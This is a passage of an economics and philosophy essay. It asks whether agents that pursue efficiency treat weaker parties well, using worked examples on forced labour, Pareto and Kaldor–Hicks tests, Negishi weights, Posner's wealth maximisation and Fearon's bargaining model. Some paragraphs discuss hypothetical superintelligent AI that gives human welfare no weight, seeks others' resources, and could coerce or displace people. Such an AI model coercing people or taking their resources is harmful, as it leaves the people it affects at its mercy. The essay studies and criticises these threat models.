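# Cooperation, efficiency and the welfare of other agents

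## The claim that efficient agents treat others well

Efficiency, in the everyday sense, means getting a result without waste. A recurring argument in economics and moral philosophy is that agents who pursue efficiency will treat others well, whether or not they care about them. Fights destroy things that both sides value. Cruelty takes effort, and it harms people whose work or business the cruel party might want later. On this view, a competent agent will trade and keep the peace, and the people around it will be better off.

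If efficient agents treat others well, nobody needs to worry much about what a powerful ruler, company or machine values, as long as it is good at getting what it wants. Its competence would protect other people in the way that conscience or law is usually expected to.

The economist Thompson (2025) gives one of the boldest versions of the claim in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson imagines a system far more capable than any human that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own. He argues that the system would still economise, because wasting resources sets back any goal, and that under fairly weak conditions it would not take everything. Garett Jones, also an economist, argues from the present. As *AGI and war* reconstructs his reasoning, the powerful already find it better to trade with the powerless than to destroy them and take what they have,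 so a still wider gap in power should not change this. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes the milder claim that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

### The terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses between actions to pursue goals. Examples include a shopper comparing prices, a firm, a state and a chess program choosing its next move.

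*Welfare* is how well a being's life goes for that being. A cow with room to graze and no sores has more welfare than a cow in a cramped stall, regardless of how much each earns the farmer. *Suffering* is the part of welfare that feels bad, such as toothache or dread. Welfare and suffering can increase together. For example, a painful job may improve a mother's life overall if the wage keeps her children in school.

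The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, whether they fight or walk away. If a buyer and seller can't agree on the price of a used car, the buyer can keep taking the bus and the seller can wait for another buyer. *Cooperation* is joint or coordinated action that leaves each participant at least as well off as at the disagreement point. Two neighbours who split the cost of a fence are cooperating. Parties are in *conflict* when they try to get their way by harming each other, or by spending money and effort to resist harm, as when the neighbours sue each other over the fence and spend more on lawyers than the disputed land is worth.

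*Surplus* is the value of what people produce minus all the costs counted in producing it. If a baker uses three pounds' worth of flour, fuel and her own time to make a loaf and sells it for four pounds, she creates a surplus of one pound. If smoke from her oven ruins a neighbour's washing and nobody charges her for it, the surplus is still one pound, because the damage wasn't counted as a cost.

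### Three steps

With these terms the argument becomes a chain:

1. Agents who pursue efficiency avoid waste.
2. Conflict and coercion are waste, so such agents cooperate.
3. Cooperation leaves the others better off and suffering less.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails, and strong evidence for one step cannot make up for the failure of another. For instance, proof that efficient agents rarely go to war would not show what terms they impose in peacetime.

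The first step is the safest. Most goals require resources, as Omohundro (2013) observes in *Rational agents have universal drives*, and an agent can usually do better at its goal with more of them. He concludes that rational systems with very different aims will all develop resource-related subgoals, which he calls "drives". Thompson suggests that thrift is one of these widely shared subgoals. The step holds only if the agent is competent enough to notice waste and itself loses something by it, since a self-interested agent has no reason to economise when the loss falls entirely on someone else. More uncomfortably, the same reasoning gives an agent with nearly any goal a reason to want the resources that other people hold.

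The second step needs much more support. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines costly conflict as an outcome that every party would swap for some other available outcome, and then asks why rational agents would reach it. They may be unable or unwilling to show each other how strong they are and how ready they are to fight. They may have no way to bind themselves to a peaceful deal. They may each commit in advance to incompatible demands. Some agents might also not find the fight costly, because a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains. Intelligence does not remove all of these obstacles. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that missing information and the difficulty of making binding promises are especially likely to spoil bargains between people and machines of roughly human ability.

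*AGI and war* raises a different difficulty for Jones's observation about the present, which is that human beings are currently the most valuable input to production, so anyone who destroys them destroys most of what there is to gain. This argument holds only as long as human beings remain the most valuable input.

The second step also conflates conflict with coercion, which can be much less wasteful. Both sides lose resources in a fight, but someone who makes a successful threat may lose almost nothing. When a mugger shows a knife and gets the wallet, nobody is injured and no property is destroyed. Showing that coercion is also wasteful requires a separate argument, for example that frightened people work badly or that guards cost more than they bring in. Such arguments may succeed in some settings, but they do not follow from the wastefulness of war.

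The third step, that cooperation leaves others better off, depends on what their outcome is compared with. By definition, cooperation leaves nobody worse off than the disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. But this guarantees very little when the disagreement point is something as bad as a beating. The step may be false if the comparison is with being left alone or getting a fair deal. The stronger party often helps set the disagreement point, and its strength also shapes the deal. Tomasik concedes that compromise bargains give more to those with more power, and he sees no way around this.

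Thompson is equally frank that, in his models, human welfare gets worse when people lose the power to punish the machine, and worse again when they lose the power to flee from it. He extends the logic to outright enslavement, where he thinks the owner's self-interest would still protect people against "gratuitous cruelty". That protection is real, but it falls far short of what most people would understand by treating others well.

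### A landowner and a worker on his land

CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, part of a free online textbook, uses an example to show the gap. Angela farms land that Bruno owns, and if she works eight hours a day she grows 46 bushels of grain. The textbook changes the rules for their dealings with each other but keeps the soil and farming methods the same.

Suppose first that Angela and Bruno trade fairly. An elected government has passed a law that guarantees Angela 23 bushels for four and a half hours' work, which leaves Bruno 12. Both then see that they can do better if she works eight hours, and they agree on 32 bushels for her and 14 for him.

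Under harsher terms there is no such law, and Bruno makes a single offer that Angela can only accept or refuse. Each of them now gets 23 bushels, but Angela does all the work, and her share is just enough to make accepting no worse than refusing. Bruno takes the entire surplus, as does anyone who can dictate the terms and is limited only by the other's freedom to refuse.

In the next case Bruno forces her to work. He threatens her with physical harm, and the government backs him. He keeps 31 bushels and gives her 15.

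In CORE Econ's account, Bruno stops at eight hours because that leaves him the most grain, and kindness plays no part. He must give Angela enough to survive and to keep her from risking escape or revolt. If she worked twelve hours, she would grow 54 bushels, but he would have to give her 28, leaving him 26. If she worked four hours, she would grow 33 and need 7, which would again leave him 26. This gives some support to the first step of the chain, since Bruno does not work Angela to exhaustion because the extra grain she grew would be less than the extra he had to give her.

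We can add a fourth case to the textbook's three. Suppose a machine can farm the land and leave Bruno 40 bushels after its costs, and that the land has no room for both the machine and Angela. Bruno would then drive Angela off, because he could get at most 31 bushels from her, even by force.

| Outcome | Landowner gets | Worker gets | Why someone could call it efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trade fairly | 14 | 32 | Neither can gain unless the other loses |
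| They trade on harsh terms | 23 | 23 | Neither can gain unless the other loses |
| He forces her to work | 31 | 15 | Neither can gain unless the other loses |
| He drives her off (supposed case) | 40 | 0 from this land | No other use of the land pays him as much |

The first three outcomes are equally efficient in economists' usual sense, although Angela gets more than twice as much grain in the first as in the third. The only inefficient arrangement is the one the law imposed for her benefit before the two of them renegotiated it, because both could still gain by changing it. The amount of grain each party gets depends on power. CORE Econ distinguishes structural power, which is the value of a party's alternatives, from bargaining power, which governs how the parties share the surplus, and Angela has neither under forced labour.

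The chain of argument looks weakest in the case of forced labour, where Angela works under threat of violence for a third of what she grows. Bruno is thrifty, no fight takes place, and Angela ends up exactly at her disagreement point, so by the definition given earlier the two are cooperating. Every step of the argument still holds on its own terms.

The surplus is also an odd measure, because it rises when Bruno can threaten Angela, even though the harvest is still 46 bushels. When she is free to refuse, he must leave her 23 bushels, and the surplus is the remaining 23. When he can threaten her, he need leave her only 15, and the surplus rises to 31. By this measure, the gain from having her on the land has gone up because the threat lets him leave her less for her work.

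### Own gain and the result for a whole system

Bruno maximises his own gain. Other agents, such as a public planner or a machine built to run a supply network, might instead maximise some result for everyone involved. People claim that efficient agents of both kinds treat others well, and often switch between the two when arguing for it, but each kind endangers others in different ways.

An agent that pursues its own gain ignores costs it does not bear. In an example from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, growers' output harms fishermen. Growers who consider only their own costs produce 80,000 units, but the efficient output is 38,000 once the fishermen's losses are included. Producing 80,000 units wastes nothing of the growers' own, but it is wasteful for the two groups combined.

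Self-interested agents can make themselves worse off in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two rational prisoners both betray and end up worse off than if neither had. Clifton notes that a binding contract would fix this. A well-known argument for the state extends this reasoning to public goods such as social order and defence. According to this argument, rational people will not provide these goods voluntarily, so they need a government to make them do it. Taylor sets it out in *The Possibility of Cooperation* in order to criticise it.

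An agent that maximises a result for the whole system would count the fishermen's losses, and to that extent it is safer for others. But it may also accept a heavy loss for one person in exchange for a larger gain spread over others, as when a planner floods a village to build a reservoir. How it treats others also depends on which result it maximises. If it maximises total grain, it has no reason to prefer the fair bargain to forced labour, since Angela grows 46 bushels either way. If it maximises everyone's welfare, it probably does have a reason, but that reason comes from the concern for Angela already included in its goal, not from efficiency.

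How much of the chain holds therefore depends on several questions. What does a measure of efficiency count, and whose losses does it leave out? Why does settling usually use up fewer resources than fighting, and how much of the saving goes to the weaker side? Does the prospect of meeting again keep a strong agent honest, and when does such an agent gain more by ruling people than by trading with them? Slavery lasted for centuries, so was it efficient, and in what sense? Can a deal that both sides accept still take unfair advantage of one of them? What happens to those who have nothing to offer, or who are harmed by a deal they had no part in? Do more efficient methods cause less suffering as technology improves? West (2017) argued that they do in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, and Buhler (2023) denies it in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that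 involve less suffering*. Finally, what can someone at the mercy of an efficient agent reasonably expect?

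## What efficiency measures and whose losses it counts

Forced labour can be efficient by economists' usual definition. But people use "efficiency" for several different measures, and an agent that maximises one may do things that another rules out. A small example shows how the four most relevant measures differ.

Suppose two farmers, A and B, each live on 10 units of grain a year. Then A gains control of the water that both farms use. The same land, seed and hours of work now yield 32 units, of which A gets 30 and B gets 2.

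*Productive efficiency* means getting the most output from given inputs. It doesn't count the welfare of the inputs, even if some of them can feel. By this measure the change is an improvement regardless of who eats the grain, because output rises from 20 units to 32 from the same inputs.

*Pareto efficiency*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, describes a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A change that benefits at least one person and harms no one is a *Pareto improvement*. A's control of the water is not a Pareto improvement, because B loses 8 units.

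*Kaldor–Hicks efficiency* is easier to satisfy. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change should pass if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If A gains 20 units and B loses 8, A could fully compensate B and still be 12 units ahead, so the change passes even if A gives B nothing.

*Total welfare* is the sum of everyone's welfare, with each being's gains and losses counted equally. To calculate it, we need to know how much a unit of grain adds to someone's welfare. A common assumption is that a person's welfare is the logarithm of what they have, so every doubling adds the same amount, and going from 2 units to 4 helps as much as going from 10 to 20. On this assumption, total welfare falls from 4.61 to 4.09, because A gains less welfare from 20 extra units than B loses from having 8 fewer.

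| Measure | From 10 and 10 to 30 and 2 | Back from 30 and 2 to 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Productive efficiency | Better: output rises from 20 to 32 | Worse: output falls from 32 to 20 |
| Pareto improvement | No: B loses 8 | No: A loses 20 |
| Kaldor–Hicks | Passes: gain 20, loss 8 | Fails: gain 8, loss 20 |
| Total welfare (logarithm) | Falls from 4.61 to 4.09 | Rises from 4.09 to 4.61 |

The verdict on total welfare depends on the choice of a logarithm. If welfare were the square root of what a person has, the total would rise from 6.32 to 6.89, and the change would count as a gain. Anyone who relies on total welfare therefore has to defend a view about how quickly the benefit of extra grain shrinks, and about whether A and B benefit equally from the same amount. Kaldor–Hicks comparisons treat a unit of grain as equally important whoever has it, which is how they seem to avoid this difficulty.

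### Why the Pareto test favours what already exists

B cannot use the Pareto test to argue for getting the water back. Undoing the change would leave A 20 units worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement, just as the original change was not. Someone who insists on Pareto improvements would have opposed the change beforehand, but once A has the water, they would also have to oppose giving it back to B.

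The comparison becomes even less favorable to B if the farmers can give each other grain. An economist would then be right to call the old arrangement, with 10 units each, inefficient and the new one, with 30 for A and 2 for B, efficient. Under the old arrangement, the farmers could have reached 22 units for A and 10 for B, which is better for A and no worse for B. Under the new one, any grain B gains must come from A.

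Economists chose such a cautious test to avoid comparing one person's happiness with another's. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that science has no way to make such comparisons, which undermined any policy that rested on adding happiness up. Econlib, an online economics library, notes that the Pareto criterion survived this attack unharmed because it doesn't require comparing people or measuring happiness in units. A change that everyone agrees to meets the criterion, regardless of how much each person gains.

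But unanimity is hard to find. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) points out that courts only hear disputes, so a ruling always produces a loser and cannot be a Pareto improvement. The same is true of almost any large policy. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) argues mathematically that, outside extreme situations, every state of the world is Pareto optimal. If that is right, the criterion gives no guidance in most real choices, because the current state and nearly every alternative satisfy it.

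People who talk about efficient policy usually mean Kaldor–Hicks efficiency rather than Pareto efficiency, and the switch is easy to miss because both are called "efficiency". A Pareto improvement sounds unobjectionable because nobody loses by it, whereas a Kaldor–Hicks improvement can impose losses of any size on anyone, provided that others gain more. Glick and Lozada argue that tests of this kind favour the wealthy.

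### What a market achieves, and for whom

The best-known result connecting self-interest with efficiency is the *first welfare theorem*, which states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys and sells as much as they want, so no market has unsold goods or unsatisfied buyers.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person's new basket of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as the old one, or they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something else they wanted. So the new baskets together cost more than everything available in the economy. Firms that were already maximizing profit could not have produced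 them, so no such arrangement is possible.

Each step relies on a condition. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, so there can be no monopolist. Everything that people care about must have a price, but in CORE Econ's example, the harm that growers did to fishermen had none. People must know what they are buying, and they must always want a little more of something. The theorem also assumes that people can get another person's goods only by buying them. That assumption is harmless in a model of a grocery market, but it rules out taking goods without paying, which is what people worry a powerful agent might do.

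Even if every condition holds, the proof doesn't depend on how much anyone owned at the start. If B begins with goods worth 2 units and A with goods worth 30, they will trade until they reach an efficient state in which B is still poor. Amartya Sen points out in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that a Pareto-efficient state can contain extreme misery alongside great luxury, as long as nothing would help the miserable except taking something from the rich. The London Review of Books, in its review of the book, describes welfare economics as a branch of ethics whose practitioners have mostly tried to avoid ethical argument. Sen's point illustrates what they miss by avoiding it, because showing that a state wastes nothing doesn't establish that anyone should put up with it.

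A philosophical essay, *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, asks whether the principle has any moral force. It has some, because it would usually be perverse to refuse to help one person if we could do so without making anyone worse off. That supports making Pareto improvements when they are available, but it doesn't justify being satisfied with an outcome just because none remain.

#### The weights hidden in a market outcome

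In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under suitable conditions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare. The weights come from the equilibrium itself.

With logarithmic welfare, it's easy to find them. Suppose A and B consume amounts *a* and *b* from a fixed total, and we want the division that maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub> ln(*a*) + *w*<sub>B</sub> ln(*b*).

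One more unit raises A's welfare by about 1/*a*, so it adds *w*<sub>A</sub>/*a* to the sum. One more unit for B adds *w*<sub>B</sub>/*b*. At the maximum, these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise moving grain from one farmer to the other would increase the sum. The weights must therefore be proportional to consumption. If the market leaves A with 30 units and B with 2, that division maximises total welfare only if A's welfare counts 15 times as much as B's.

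Nobody in the market chose that ratio, and no trader is trying to maximise the sum. But anyone who says that a market outcome is best for society as a whole, and not merely Pareto efficient, has to accept some such weighting. The weighting favours the rich more heavily the more an extra unit matters to the poor. If the benefit of an extra unit were inversely proportional to the square of what a person had, rather than to the amount itself as with logarithmic welfare, A would count 225 times as much as B.

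Negishi's weights also connect markets with Kaldor–Hicks. A unit of consumption does less good to the rich, but for small changes, multiplying each person's welfare gain by their consumption exactly cancels this difference, leaving a plain sum of units gained and lost. Someone who adds up money without asking who gets it is therefore using Negishi's weights, even if they don't realize it.

When a change is large, the choice of weights can even determine whether it counts as a gain or a loss. A's control of the water reduces the weighted sum under the equal weights that fit the original 10 and 10, but increases it substantially under the weights of 15 to 1 that fit the outcome. The second set of weights favors A so heavily because the change itself made A rich.

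Some economists deliberately put these weights into their models. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) examines the models economists use to estimate how much the world should spend on preventing climate change. A model that maximised global welfare would recommend equalising incomes between rich and poor regions. Modellers who wanted advice about carbon and not about world poverty added Negishi weights, which freeze the existing distribution of income. Stanton objects that most people who use the models don't know they contain this ethical assumption.

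### Posner and Dworkin on whether wealth is a value

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in *The Economics of Justice* (1981) that "wealth maximisation" is a better foundation for ethics than utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. He defined wealth as the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for a thing or, if they already own it, what they would demand to give it up.

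In *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a critical review of Posner's book, Hammond (1982) sets out Posner's case for preferring wealth maximisation to utilitarianism. Posner argued that utility is hard to measure, whereas people reveal what they would pay. Utilitarians must also count the pleasure that a cruel or envious person gets from other people's misfortunes. Critics of utilitarianism imagine a "utility monster" who enjoys things so intensely that utilitarians should sacrifice everyone else to him. Posner replied that in a wealth-maximising system the monster can do only what his budget allows, because his victims have rights and he must pay them whatever they demand.

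Posner also appealed to consent. People who buy lottery tickets can't complain if they lose, and he thought people likewise accept in advance many rules that make them richer on average, even though a rule may sometimes leave them worse off.

These arguments have some force. A person can usually get rich in a well-run market only by providing things that others want, and giving resources to the highest bidder often puts them to good use. Posner's protection against the monster also depends less on anyone's kindness than utilitarian protection does, but it depends entirely on the victims having rights to sell. Hammond asks about young children with callous parents, and whether animals with cruel owners must wait for a humane society to buy them.

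The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin challenged the theory's premise that wealth is a value. In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), he imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for two dollars, and that Amartya would pay three dollars for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. By Posner's definition, society is now a dollar richer, because the book has moved to someone who would pay more for it. Dworkin denied that society is better off in *any* respect. If he is right, wealth is not even one value to weigh against others, such as fairness. It may be useful for getting things that are valuable, but an increase in wealth that brings none of them has no value.

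He then made the example harsher. Derek is poor, sick and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for two dollars only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and content, and would spend three dollars on the small chance that he might read it one day. Wealth still rises when the tyrant gives Amartya the book, but the transfer is clearly bad in some ways and it is hard to find anything good about it. Amartya would pay more because he has more money, not because he has more use for the book.

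Dworkin also objected that we can't use the theory to decide who should own what to begin with. What people will pay depends on what they already own, so we need a distribution of rights before we can calculate which distribution would maximise wealth.

Posner (1980) replied to Dworkin in the same journal, in *The Value of Wealth*, and returned to the dispute in his book. Hammond reports that Posner thought the problem about starting points was exaggerated. Posner argued that even changing the liability rules for every car accident would not alter prices so much that we could no longer compare society's wealth before and after. Hammond answers that this is an empirical claim and Posner gives no figures for it. Posner's argument also works best for modest reforms in a society that has already settled the ownership of people and things. It helps less with the questions on which a theory of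 justice should be clearest, such as whether people own their own labour.

In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), Posner fell back on a more modest defence of wealth maximisation. He held that the strongest argument for it is pragmatic, since people in societies with fairly free markets tend to be richer, freer and more content. This is a much better argument, but it concedes most of Dworkin's point. If we should pursue wealth because it tends to bring freedom and contentment, we have no reason to pursue it where it brings neither.

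#### How the sums can contradict themselves

Posner valued adding up money for its precision. According to Hammond, this precision is partly an illusion, because economists have known since 1941 that the Kaldor–Hicks test can rank one state above a second and the second above the first.

The contradiction can arise with just two people, some bread and some butter. Both people prefer one loaf with one pat of butter to two loaves alone or two pats alone. On Monday, A has two loaves and B has one pat. On Tuesday, A has one loaf and B has two pats.

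Moving from Monday's arrangement to Tuesday's passes the test because B could then give A a pat of butter, which would leave B with one pat as before and A with buttered bread instead of two dry loaves. Moving back also passes, because A could then give B a loaf, which would leave A with one loaf, as on Tuesday, and B with buttered bread instead of two pats of butter. Since the test doesn't require these transfers to take place, an agent that followed it faithfully could switch between the two arrangements forever without either person getting buttered bread.

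The trouble arises when a change is large enough to alter what things are worth relative to one another. Hammond describes a solution, measuring everyone's willingness to pay from one fixed starting point, but considers it hopelessly impractical because people would have to remember what they would have paid in circumstances that vanished long ago. Comparisons of total welfare avoid the problem, because they can't be circular if each person's welfare depends in a fixed way on what they have.

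### Toxic waste and willingness to pay

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed an internal memo that applied this way of counting to pollution. The memo suggested that the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries, and called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages "impeccable". It caused an uproar when it leaked.

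The memo gave three reasons. First, the cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings lost to illness and death, which are lowest where wages are lowest. Second, adding a little pollution to a clean place probably does less harm than adding the same amount to a dirty one. Third, people want a clean environment more as they grow richer, and a slightly higher risk of a cancer that strikes in old age matters less where many children die before they are five. Summers later said that the memo was meant to be ironic and to provoke thought. Its reasoning is still worth following because it applies an ordinary method where the results are shocking.

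Suppose A has 30 units and B has 2. A load of waste would harm A as much as losing a tenth of what he has, so he would pay 3 units to be rid of it. It would harm B twice as badly in proportion, as much as losing a fifth of what she has, because she has no doctor. Yet she could offer only 0.4 units to keep it away. Measured by willingness to pay, sending the waste to B saves 2.6 units. But total welfare falls, because B suffers more from the waste than A would have. B's offer is small because she is poor, but under this method a small offer counts as evidence of a small harm.

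The memo's first reason shows the same defect more clearly. If the cost of a worker's death is the wages she would have earned, then that cost is low when wages are low, and someone who pushed wages down further would reduce it.

Defenders of the memo make a serious point when they reply that both A and B gain if A actually *pays* B one unit to take the waste. B then has 3 units, and the waste harms her as much as losing a fifth of them would, so she is as well off as if she had 2.4 units and no waste. A has 29 units and no waste, which is better than 30 with it. Banning the trade out of concern for B would leave her worse off, with 2 units.

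The reply succeeds if B receives the money, knows what is in the barrels and is free to refuse. In practice a government or a landowner may take the payment while people downwind breathe the fumes. The memo says that critics would appeal to such things as moral rights and inadequate markets, and that the same objections could be used against practically every Bank proposal to free up trade. This is meant as a warning to the critics, but it could equally be a reason to examine the other proposals more closely.

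### Redistributing afterwards

Most economists who recommend efficient policies see efficiency as one goal alongside a fair distribution, and they believe that it is usually best to pursue the two separately. This approach has theoretical support from the *second welfare theorem*, according to which a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient state if someone first redistributes resources in the right way. The theorem requires the conditions of the first welfare theorem, plus some technical ones that mainly rule out large economies of scale.

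For the two farmers, the advice is to let A have the water and then share the grain. If A hands over 14 units, both have 16, and total welfare is 5.55, compared with 4.61 at the start. Even if A hands over only 8 units, just enough to compensate B, total welfare rises to 5.39. On this view, someone who blocks the change for B's sake is making a mistake, since B could have 16 units and will instead have 10. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994) makes a related argument about courts. It says that a legal rule favouring the poor discourages work much as a tax does and also distorts other behaviour, so it is better to keep the rules efficient and redistribute through taxes.

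Hammond observes that Posner's economic efficiency and Pareto efficiency would be equivalent if people could make unrestricted lump-sum transfers. A lump-sum transfer is one whose size doesn't depend on anyone's behavior. Real taxes are rarely like this. A tax on grain gives A a reason to grow less, so the farmers can't quite reach 16 units each, but they could fall well short of that and still do better than 10.

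Even with better taxation, there is a more basic limit: the theorem shows that redistribution is possible, but assumes that someone is willing and able to carry it out. That may be reasonable in a democracy with a working tax system. But A now holds 30 of the 32 units, and his pursuit of gain gives him no reason to part with 14 of them. If A also controls the government, the promise of later redistribution is worth nothing to B. Thompson's imagined machine, which gives human welfare no weight, would have no reason to redistribute either. Separating efficiency from fairness is therefore sensible advice for a public-spirited government, but it offers no reassurance about an agent that cares only about efficiency.

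Economists also disagree about what to do when there is no one to redistribute, as between countries. One response is to use Negishi weights, which give the policy that would be best if redistribution between regions is ruled out and we choose not to use climate policy as a substitute for it. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's paper, rejects this. It argues that good policies weigh each person's welfare equally *even if* global redistribution never happens, and that a Negishi-weighted calculation instead multiplies the effect on each person by that person's wealth. I think the commentary has the stronger argument, at least in the two-farmer case, because if nobody will compensate B, that is a reason to take B's loss more seriously when deciding about the water.

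The choice has practical consequences. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) uses theory and a standard climate-economy model to examine how the weights given to different regions affect the recommended carbon price. Economists have long known that such prices depend heavily on the weight given to future people. The paper describes it as surprising that they have paid much less attention to the weight given to poor people alive today.

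### A being that suffers and owns nothing

B has at least 2 units and can offer something to prevent harm. Some beings, such as pigs on a farm, feel pain but have no property, wages or vote.

An agent that maximises productive efficiency would treat a pig's suffering like the temperature of the barn, as something that matters only through its effect on output and costs. The agent has a reason to relieve pain that slows the pig's growth, but it also has a reason to build cramped stalls if they save more in heating and labour than they cost in lost meat.

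An agent that accepts only Pareto improvements would treat the pig differently depending on whether the pig's losses can block a change. If they can't, the agent ignores the pig. If they can, the agent would never make the pig's life worse for somebody else's benefit. This protects the pig strongly against new harms but does little for a pig that is already suffering. A wider stall costs the farmer money, so building one is not a Pareto improvement unless someone makes up the farmer's loss. Without that compensation, the pig is stuck with its existing harms, as B was once A had the water.

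An agent that maximises Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, measured by willingness to pay, would relieve the pig only if some human would pay enough for it. Posner accepted this: "Animals count, but only insofar as they enhance wealth." He also accepted that, under his theory, people who cannot earn enough to support themselves have no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with wealth happens to care about them. He admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities" but saw no way to avoid it. He even objected to theories based on the rules people would choose if they didn't know their own abilities, because such people would provide for the unproductive. Hammond comments that the theory, taken to its conclusion, would mean letting people who have outlived their usefulness die like old sheep whose wool has run out.

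Evans (2006), in *To What Extent Does Wealth Maximization Benefit Farmed Animals?*, argues that wealth maximisation could help pigs sooner than a campaign for animal rights, because what people would pay to prevent cruelty is part of wealth. He cites a report that more than two-thirds of Americans find it unacceptable that no federal law protects the welfare of animals on farms. Since farms still use methods that most people dislike, Evans infers that the market fails to reflect what people want, and that a ban on gestation crates, the narrow cages in which farmers confine pregnant sows, might prove efficient. He may be right about the crates, but the calculation depends on how much people would give up to prevent the cruelty, which a survey of their disapproval doesn't measure. If people stopped caring, the crates would count as efficient again, even though the sows would suffer just as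 much.

The answer would also change if the pig had a right not to be harmed and someone could bargain on its behalf. The agent would then have to ask what payment would make up for the pain, instead of what the pig would pay for relief. The pig would pay nothing for relief, but possibly no sum would make up for its pain. The pig suffers the same amount either way, so whoever assigns the rights decides whether that suffering counts for nothing or for more than the farm is worth.

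Only an agent that maximises total welfare would count the pig's pain directly, even if nobody owned the pig, paid for it or pitied it. It would widen the stall whenever this helped the pig more than the cost harmed others. But it would also leave the pig in pain if that benefited others enough. If the pig's life were mostly suffering, the agent might find it cheaper to kill the pig painlessly than to improve its life.

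## Why a settlement costs less than a fight, and what the weaker side gets

People who face a stronger agent can often both bargain with it and fight it, which a pig can't do with a farmer. The argument that efficient agents treat others well depends heavily on this ability. If the stronger side would lose something by fighting, it has a reason to settle, even if it gives the weaker side's welfare no weight.

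The political scientist James Fearon worked out the standard version of this argument in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), where he tried to explain why wars keep happening despite the losses they cause. He argued that even a government that is sure to win would rather have the spoils without paying for the war, and its enemy would rather lose the same territory without the deaths. Some deal should therefore exist that both prefer to fighting. Many scholars thought they could explain a war by showing that both governments expected to gain more than they lost, but Fearon's argument means they also have to explain why the two sides didn't make that deal.

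### The range of peaceful deals

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of grain. If they fight, the winner takes all the grain. A wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins.

On average, A would win 70 units and use up 10 fighting, so the fight is worth 60 to A. B would win 30 on average and also use up 10, so the fight is worth 20 to B. The two values add up to only 80 because the fight destroys 20.

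Now suppose they divide the grain without fighting. A does better than in a fight if it gets more than 60. B does better if it gets more than 20, which means A gets less than 80. So both sides prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80 to a fight. This *bargaining range* is 20 units wide, the same amount the fight would have destroyed.

In general, if the whole stake is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Suppose a settlement gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers it to fighting when *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range that both sides prefer is therefore as wide as the sum of their costs. A change in the odds moves this range up or down but can't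 close it.

The result needs a few assumptions:

- There is one true probability that A would win, and both sides know this.
- Neither side loves risk. Each likes half the grain for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing.
- The two sides can divide the stake in any proportion.
- Neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake.

Fearon thought these assumptions were fairly easy to satisfy. He compared a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler and named only Hitler as a possible example.

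Fearon's bigger simplification was to treat each side as a single agent that bears its own costs. Rulers often gain from a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon left such cases aside, although he believed they mattered a great deal in practice. Suppose A's ruler bears none of the 10 units that the war costs his country, and expects the war to strengthen his hold on power, a gain worth 15 units to him. Fighting is then worth 85 to him. B won't accept less than 20, so no division satisfies both. The ruler goes to war, which is efficient by his own measure because that measure leaves out most of the losses.

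### What the weaker side gets

If A is much stronger and wins with probability 0.95, and each side loses 5 units by fighting, then fighting is worth 90 to A and nothing to B. Both sides still prefer a settlement, but now A gets between 90 and 100 and B gets between 0 and 10.

Fearon's formula doesn't determine which division in the range the two sides will choose. If A knows B's costs and can make a single demand that B must accept or fight, A does best by demanding the most B will give up without fighting. That leaves B with 20 units when A's chance of winning is 0.7 and with nothing when it is 0.95. Bruno was in A's position when he made Angela one offer for her labour.

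The mathematician John Nash proposed a more even-handed answer in 1950. He listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. It should waste nothing, and it should treat the two sides alike if their situations are alike. It shouldn't depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, or on options that neither side would have chosen. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The two sides should choose the division that maximizes the product of A's and B's gains over the disagreement point.

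When the odds are 0.7, A's disagreement point is 60 and B's is 20. A division of 70 to 30 gives each side a gain of 10, for a product of 100. A division of 75 to 25 gives gains of 15 and 5, for a product of 75. The best division is 70 to 30 because it gives the largest product. When the odds are 0.95, the same rule gives 95 to 5. In both cases each side gets what it would get by fighting plus half of the saving.

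This can be written as a formula. If *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are what fighting is worth to each side, then

A's share = (100 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / 2.

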